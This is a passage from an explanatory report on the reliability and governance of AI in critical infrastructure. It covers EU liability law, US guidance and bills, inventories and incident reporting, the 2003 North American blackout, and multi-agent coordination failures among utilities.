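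The Directive still leaves large gaps. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to private property, and lost or corrupted personal data. A farmer could not claim for damage to a tractor used only for work, and a shop owned by a company could not claim at all. Both would depend on contracts or on national law, which usually requires them to show fault. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

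A supplier could also argue that it sold information, which the Directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice decided, under the older law, that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A recommendation to release 150 cubic metres per second is also advice. The resident would answer that the fault lay in how the software worked, since it dropped a figure it had received. That seems the better argument when the software has lost a range, but it is weaker if the software worked as designed and gave poor advice.

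### Guidance and bills outside the EU

The US government's most relevant document is still a plan. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, April 2026) sets out how the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) intends to adapt its voluntary AI risk framework for infrastructure. The profile would help operators choose safeguards and explain their needs to suppliers. The page for NIST's *Concept Note* invites operators and suppliers to join a group that will comment as the work proceeds.

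Sheh and Stanley list deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation among the strict requirements of infrastructure. Three of these show how hard it is to fit AI advice into older engineering practice.

A deterministic system always produces the same output from the same input. Language models often don't, as Rabanser and colleagues found when agents failed at tasks they had already solved. But determinism would not have helped on the night of the storm, because a deterministic interface would have dropped the range every time.

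A system degrades gracefully if it loses functions step by step as parts fail and makes this clear to its users, as the reservoir system would if it reported that it had no forecast. A system is fail-safe if a failure leaves the equipment in a safe state, but in some storms a dam has no safe state. A useful profile would have to specify what operators should do in such cases, for example by defining a permitted range of releases in advance.

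In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries published the voluntary *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They advise operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether a particular use is justified, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. Considering whether to use AI is useful advice for the reservoir's flood map, which a hydraulic model could produce more reliably.

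Congress is considering stronger measures, but they address dangerous advanced models rather than faults between components. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of the most advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

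Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

An approved model could still receive a forecast without its range. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule might help a resident if the language model itself did something its developer had not intended. The rule fits the storm case poorly, because the model applied the operating rules correctly to the number it received.

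Reid and colleagues' 2026 report for the Australian government is closer to the problem because it covers interacting AI agents. Its three tiers of governance also bear on liability. A single organisation can make someone responsible for each hand-off, several organisations have to agree beforehand who is responsible, and on the open internet there may be nobody to assign responsibility. But the report leaves out systems without agents, and rules written only for agents would not cover the kind of fault in this example.

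### What would four practical measures fix?

Regulators or buyers could ask for a list of components, notice of changes, incident reports and a named owner for each system. These measures would make it easier to find a fault between models and to establish who should have prevented it, although they would not make any model more accurate.

A component inventory is the natural first step, because the authority cannot react to a fault in a model it does not know it uses. Sheh and Stanley mention AI bills of materials, which list a system's ingredients, as a way to make recommendations traceable. However, a list of components alone would not have revealed the missing range, because all six were present and correct. The inventory also has to cover the connections between components. For the reservoir, that means five more entries, each listing the fields that one component sends and the fields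 that the next accepts. An engineer who compared the two lists for the forecast would find a range in only one of them.

Such a list is easy to write but tedious to maintain. Suppliers may object that it exposes trade secrets, and utilities have a stronger objection, that attackers could use it to find weak points. The AI Act partly addresses this concern by requiring high-risk infrastructure systems to be registered with national authorities instead of in the EU's database. A regulator that collects inventories, as New York's does, could also keep any entries on hand-offs confidential.

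A supplier can alter a model without changing its name, so an inventory may not reveal the change. Change notices let the authority test the new version on past storms before using it in a real one. If five suppliers each update their components four times a year and each retest takes three working days, the authority would spend 60 working days a year on retests. Grouping the updates into four releases would reduce that to 12 days, but it would make it harder to tell which update caused a problem, and urgent security repairs could not wait for the next release.

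Cloud suppliers have reason to resist keeping an old version available for each cautious customer, because doing so is expensive. The AI Act may discourage updates. A system installed before December 2027 stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, so a private operator could be tempted to keep an outdated model. If replacing the language model counts as a significant change, the operator would have to bring the whole system into compliance. A public authority has less to gain from waiting because it has to comply by 2030 even if it changes nothing.

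Incident reports let one operator learn from another's failure. Under Article 73 of the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists draft EU guidance on how to apply these rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

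The legal threshold leaves out many of the most instructive cases. If the engineer notices that the range is missing and orders a larger release, no serious incident has occurred, and a second authority with the same software will not learn of the fault. A silent fault can also run for days before anyone becomes aware of it and the time limit begins. A separate, confidential channel for near misses would fill the gap, but it would take staff time and produce many reports of little value. Operators and suppliers would also worry that a regulator or a claimant's lawyer might use the reports against them, so a regulator would have to decide whether getting the information mattered more than being able to punish.

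The last measure is to name the people responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines how companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models should do this. Under the voluntary code, they should assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They should also give the people concerned enough staff, money, computing power and access to information.

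A water authority could use the scheme even though the code does not apply to it. Its board could oversee the risk, and the head of reservoir operations could own it. A technical team could monitor the system, and an auditor who did not help to build it could provide assurance. The technical team should also have a named person responsible for each hand-off, because the owner of the forecaster and the owner of the language model could each reasonably assume that the other was responsible for the range.

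Naming an owner requires little beyond the time of the people involved, and it would probably have done more than the other three measures to prevent the original fault. The people named are likely to object, because an owner who cannot delay an update, pay for a test or withhold a flood map would take the blame for a system that somebody else controls. The authority should therefore write those powers into the job description before it names anyone.

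## Could one failure disrupt essential services on a large scale?

A failure of the reservoir system could flood one town. A failure could disrupt essential services across a whole region only if four conditions held at once: people or machines acted on the system's output before anyone could check it, the services depended so closely on one another that losing one endangered the next, many operators shared the faulty component, and staff could not restore the service by hand.

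The chance that all four conditions hold is never higher than the chance of the least likely one. If each held in 30% of serious failures and they were unrelated, all four would coincide in less than 1%. But they are probably related, since a heatwave, for example, loads every power line in a region, leaves operators less time to decide and keeps repair crews busy. If the same emergencies produced all four conditions, they could coincide in as many as 30% of serious failures.

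### The blackout of August 2003

Failures on this scale can happen without modern AI. On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area with about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) cites cost estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion for the United States alone.

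The control rooms relied on a chain of programs that resembled a compound system. One program combined measurements into a model of the grid, another used that model to calculate what would happen if a line failed, and a third sounded alarms. The main organisations involved were FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron, and MISO, the regional coordinator that was supposed to warn FirstEnergy of trouble.

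| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's model of the grid stops giving usable results |
| 13:31 | A 597-megawatt generating unit in northern Ohio shuts down |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls |
| 14:54 | The backup computer fails too |
| 15:05 to 15:41 | Three of FirstEnergy's main lines touch trees and shut off |
| 15:42 | FirstEnergy's control room and computer staff first discuss the alarm failure |
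| 16:05:57 | A fourth main line shuts off, and the cascade begins |
| 16:13 | More than 508 generating units at 265 power plants are down |

MISO's model first failed because a line had gone out of service and nobody had yet set up the link between two programs that would report this to the model. An analyst corrected the entry by hand. While looking for the fault, the analyst had switched off the timer that ran the model every five minutes, then forgot to switch it back on and went to lunch. Staff noticed at about 14:40, but the model failed again because another line had shut off and its status wasn't linked automatically either. The model was fully working again by 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

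FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled while processing a single alarm, and new readings piled up behind it. The control room stopped receiving alarms, and the system had no way to signal that they had failed. When the main computer failed at 14:41, its programs moved to the backup with the alarm program still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff restarted the main machine by 15:08. Their checks showed every expected program running, but the alarms were still frozen, and the staff did not ask the control room whether the alarms worked.

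This was silent degradation in a system dating from 1995. The backup did not help because it inherited the fault, much as a second language model may share the errors of the first.

The rest of FirstEnergy's system kept collecting accurate readings and sending them to neighbouring utilities. At 14:32 one of them phoned about a main line that had briefly shut off. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. For almost an hour and a half, the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was fine.

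The three lines that failed, starting at 15:05, were within their emergency limits, but FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to them. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines, and smaller lines began to fail too.

At 16:05:57 a protective relay, an automatic safety device, disconnected a fourth main line that had no short circuit. A relay of this kind calculates

Z = V / I,

where V is the voltage and I is the current. In a short circuit, the voltage falls and the current rises, so Z drops and the relay cuts off the line. A severe overload also lowers Z. With the voltage at about 91% of normal and the current at 120% of the line's rating, Z was about a quarter lower than at full voltage and rated current.

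The relay worked as designed. Similar relays then disconnected line after line in Ohio and Michigan, and within about seven minutes the blackout had reached Ontario and New York.

Investigators calculated that FirstEnergy could have averted the blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed. The area that went dark had a demand of 61,800 megawatts. Assuming the same number of people per megawatt in both areas, disconnecting about 1.2 million people would have kept the power on for almost 49 million others. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for disconnecting customers in this way. Once its operators knew about the alarms, they had only about 24 minutes to recognise the emergency and choose whom to disconnect, and they never declared an emergency.

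Software was only part of the cause of the 2003 blackout. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force also blamed FirstEnergy for not understanding how weak its grid was around Cleveland and for neglecting the trees near its power lines, and the regional coordinators for failing to give effective warnings. At 15:05, just before the first of three lines failed, the grid could still have withstood any one of more than 800 possible faults, but not several in a row that nobody responded to.

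The blackout stopped spreading partly because disturbances weaken with distance and denser networks of high-voltage lines absorbed them. Some areas also separated from the failing grid and had enough generation of their own to keep running. Most of New England kept its power this way, helped by automatic cuts in demand.

Most of the four conditions held that afternoon. Relays can act in less than a tenth of a second, and neighbouring grids depended on one another. People could not stop the cascade by hand, and restoring power everywhere took days. No single shared component failed, but relays on many lines had similar settings, which had much the same effect.

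### Are such accidents inevitable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are bound to have accidents that nobody foresaw. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. They are also tightly coupled, so one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. Eventually, several small failures will combine. Extra safety devices may not prevent this, because each one adds parts that can interact with the rest.

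The 2003 blackout partly fits Perrow's theory of normal accidents. The backup computer and the relays were both safety devices, and the relays helped spread the blackout. But Perrow later described a normal accident as one in which everyone tries very hard to be safe, and FirstEnergy had neglected to trim the trees near its power lines and had given its operators no simulator training for emergencies. The investigators wrote in their covering letter that the blackout could have been prevented.

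Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, were more hopeful. They studied organisations that run hazardous systems with few serious accidents, including air traffic control, naval aircraft carriers and nuclear power operations. In their account, these organisations train constantly for emergencies, treat small mistakes as warnings, give people overlapping duties so that one can notice another's error, and let those who know most about a problem decide, whatever their rank.

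Operators in FirstEnergy's control room had few of these habits. An operator responsible for voltage worked across the hall from those who watched the power lines. They kept separate handwritten logs, had no systematic briefing at shift changes and rarely shared clues they received by phone.

Experience alone cannot easily settle the dispute. An organisation that has gone 30 years without a catastrophe may be well run or lucky. The formula for trials without a failure implies only that its yearly risk is probably below about one in ten. Safe years do not refute Perrow's theory either, because it predicts an eventual accident without specifying when.

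A water authority can apply Perrow's theory by reducing connections and allowing more time between a recommendation and the gates moving. It can also apply the Berkeley research by running drills, reporting near misses and giving engineers the authority to refuse. But the Berkeley practices depend on staff learning how their system fails, and each time a supplier replaces a model, some of what they have learned may no longer apply.

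### How far does AI meet the four conditions today?

There is limited evidence that people or machines act on AI output too quickly to check it. In the cases from flood warning, emergency calls and clinics, a person still decides. Some newer uses are faster, such as Emerald AI's software for cutting data centres' power use. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* lists real-time load management among the ways infrastructure operators use AI, and names multi-agent decision support as a recent addition. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* says that AI that acts without human oversight or forms the main basis for federal decisions is spreading rapidly. Both publications argue for stronger protection, so inventories like those New York has ordered would be better evidence of how common such uses are.

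The evidence that services depend on one another is much stronger. The 2003 blackout crossed state and national borders in minutes. AI adds a circular dependence. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) point out that infrastructure increasingly relies on AI, while AI relies on data centres that need power, water and telecommunications. Suppose a utility plans repairs with an AI system that runs in a data centre with backup fuel for 24 hours. In a four-day blackout, the utility would have to manage without the system for the last three days.

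If many utilities use the same cloud service and it goes down, they all lose the AI system's advice at once, but they know it has failed. An error in a shared model may give them all the same wrong advice without their knowing. Using different suppliers helps with outages but may not prevent shared errors, because different models also make correlated errors.

Sharing a model can make a regional failure far more likely without increasing the average number of failures. Suppose ten neighbouring utilities each use a demand forecaster that fails badly on 1% of hot days. If the failures are independent, at least five forecasts fail together on about one hot day in 40 million. If all ten utilities use the same forecaster and it fails for all of them at once, ten forecasts fail together on one hot day in 100. The average is 0.1 failures per hot day in both cases, but simultaneous failures are harder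 to manage because a utility that is short of power usually buys some from its neighbours, which may then be short too.

Advocates of stronger protection often assume that such sharing is already widespread. In *The Invisible Backbone*, Americans for Responsible Innovation describes AI as embedded in government, defence and critical infrastructure, and argues that the United States should recognise the AI sector as critical infrastructure. The group warns that a single attack on the technology behind AI could cascade across industries, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). This argument is plausible, but it doesn't measure the risk. To estimate that, a regulator would need to know which utilities use which models, and for which decisions.

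The best evidence on restoring services by hand is the SANS survey, in which many respondents did not know whether their sites could do so for long. Pendleton and colleagues expect the problem to grow as AI gradually replaces workers, because fewer people will be able to intervene or reverse a decision.

### When every operator's system works

Services can also fail across a region even when each operator's system works as intended. Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) sorts failures among interacting AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and describes seven factors that raise the risk. Utilities mostly share the same goals, so miscoordination is the most relevant of the three.

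Suppose two water authorities release water into two branches of the same river. Each branch can carry 250 cubic metres per second, and the channel where they meet can carry 400. In a storm, each authority's AI system recommends a release of 250, and both monitors approve. The town below the junction receives 500 and floods. Testing either system alone would not have revealed the danger, because neither had data on the other's release.

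One of the seven risk factors is that agents have different information. The 2003 blackout is an example involving people. FirstEnergy used an emergency rating of 1,310 megavolt-amperes for the fourth line, 22% higher than the 1,076 used by its neighbours and the regional coordinators. Investigators could not determine when or why the ratings had diverged.

The network that connects the agents also matters. If the power company, the water authority and the ambulance service all rely on one weather forecast, an error in it reaches all three, and their plans may still be consistent with each other.

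Hammond and colleagues also list destabilising dynamics, which can arise when each system reacts to what the others have just done. For example, 40 data centres might each run software that moves 50 megawatts of computing to whichever hour was cheapest the night before. A single data centre would save money this way, but all 40 together would add 2,000 megawatts to that hour and make it expensive, so the next night they would all move to another one. Assigning them different hours would help, but better price forecasts might not unless each forecast accounted for the other 39 data centres.

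*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* includes case studies of coordination failures in driving and of false statements spreading through networks of AI systems. These case studies provide evidence for the mechanisms but do not show how often utilities would encounter them. The remedy for the two water authorities is to agree on a joint limit on water releases before the storm and have both monitors enforce it.

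### Why act before the evidence is complete?

Pendleton and colleagues argue that infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can protect against its risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and say utilities have struggled with the resulting cyber threats ever since. They consider the stakes higher now because a failed AI control system could leave customers without electricity or water.

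Their case for urgency is mainly about cost. Changing course may be too expensive or impractical once operators have built their work around AI. They also believe that the current surge of investment can pay for added protection, but that this opportunity will not last. They address their proposals to federal and state governments, businesses and other organisations.

AI changes so fast that some of today's safeguards may soon be useless. For example, a quality gate tuned to one model may need new thresholds when the model changes. But a separate river gauge, a list of shared suppliers and staff who can work by hand remain useful whatever model an authority buys. They are also easier to keep than to rebuild. Experienced engineers can hold an annual drill in a few days, but training replacements after they retire could take years.

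Kolasky, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper, makes a more specific proposal in a separate article. *From Code to Concrete* calls for mapping, hardening and stress-testing the systems that AI depends on, so that a failure in one component does not bring down the rest. For a water authority, mapping would mean finding out who supplies its forecaster and which cloud service that supplier uses.

In earlier advice that did not depend on AI, PCAST (2024), the council of scientists and engineers that advises the US president, listed ten possible measures of resilience. They include how long a service takes to restart after a complete shutdown, whether it can switch to manual operation, how it operates without communications, and which dependencies could make several parts fail together. Each sector would set its own targets. These measures would be useful even if large-scale AI failures turned out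 to be rare, because storms and equipment faults also cause shutdowns.

Protecting against attackers addresses only part of the problem. The OT Cyber Coalition held four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and produced 18 recommendations, with stronger basic cybersecurity and AI-enabled defences among the main themes. However, good security would not have fixed the overgrown trees or failed alarms at FirstEnergy.

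### The outages of November 2026

A recent series of outages shows how hard it can be to tell whether AI caused a failure. Within about a week in mid-November 2026, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency had technical problems that disrupted email, delayed banking and grounded aircraft for hours. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the Trump administration saw "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that an attack caused them. They also reported that Microsoft attributed its outage partly to a failure during a server upgrade.

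AI had an indirect role in at least one outage. AI tools are finding more software flaws, organisations are hurrying to repair them, and a hurried repair can break something else. According to the Associated Press, the US director of national intelligence blamed such repairs for the NSA's outage.

On 18 November, officials were mainly denying that the outages were cyberattacks, according to ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026). Six days later, ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) reported an explanation that covered more than the NSA. This does not necessarily contradict the statement that the outages were unlinked, because several organisations could have been rushing out repairs for the same reason without one failure causing another.

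"AI caused an outage" could mean that a model gave bad advice and someone followed it, that an attacker used AI, or that people made a mistake while fixing a flaw that AI had found. Only the first would be a reliability failure of the kind the reservoir system could have, and none of these official explanations describes such a failure.

A cluster of failures can also arise by chance. If major outages occurred independently at an average of one a week, the chance of a given week having five or more would be

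1 − e⁻¹ × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24) = 0.37%.

The chance of at least one such week in a year is about 17%. The true rate of major outages may be quite different, but the calculation shows why one bad week is weak evidence that the outages had a common cause.

Finding the causes of a large failure can take months. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force published its final report on the 2003 blackout in April 2004. Its interim report had missed one of the four groups of causes, FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own grid. Even in the final report, the computer simulation of the cascade had only reached 16:10:40, and the investigators' explanations of later events were still their best hypotheses.
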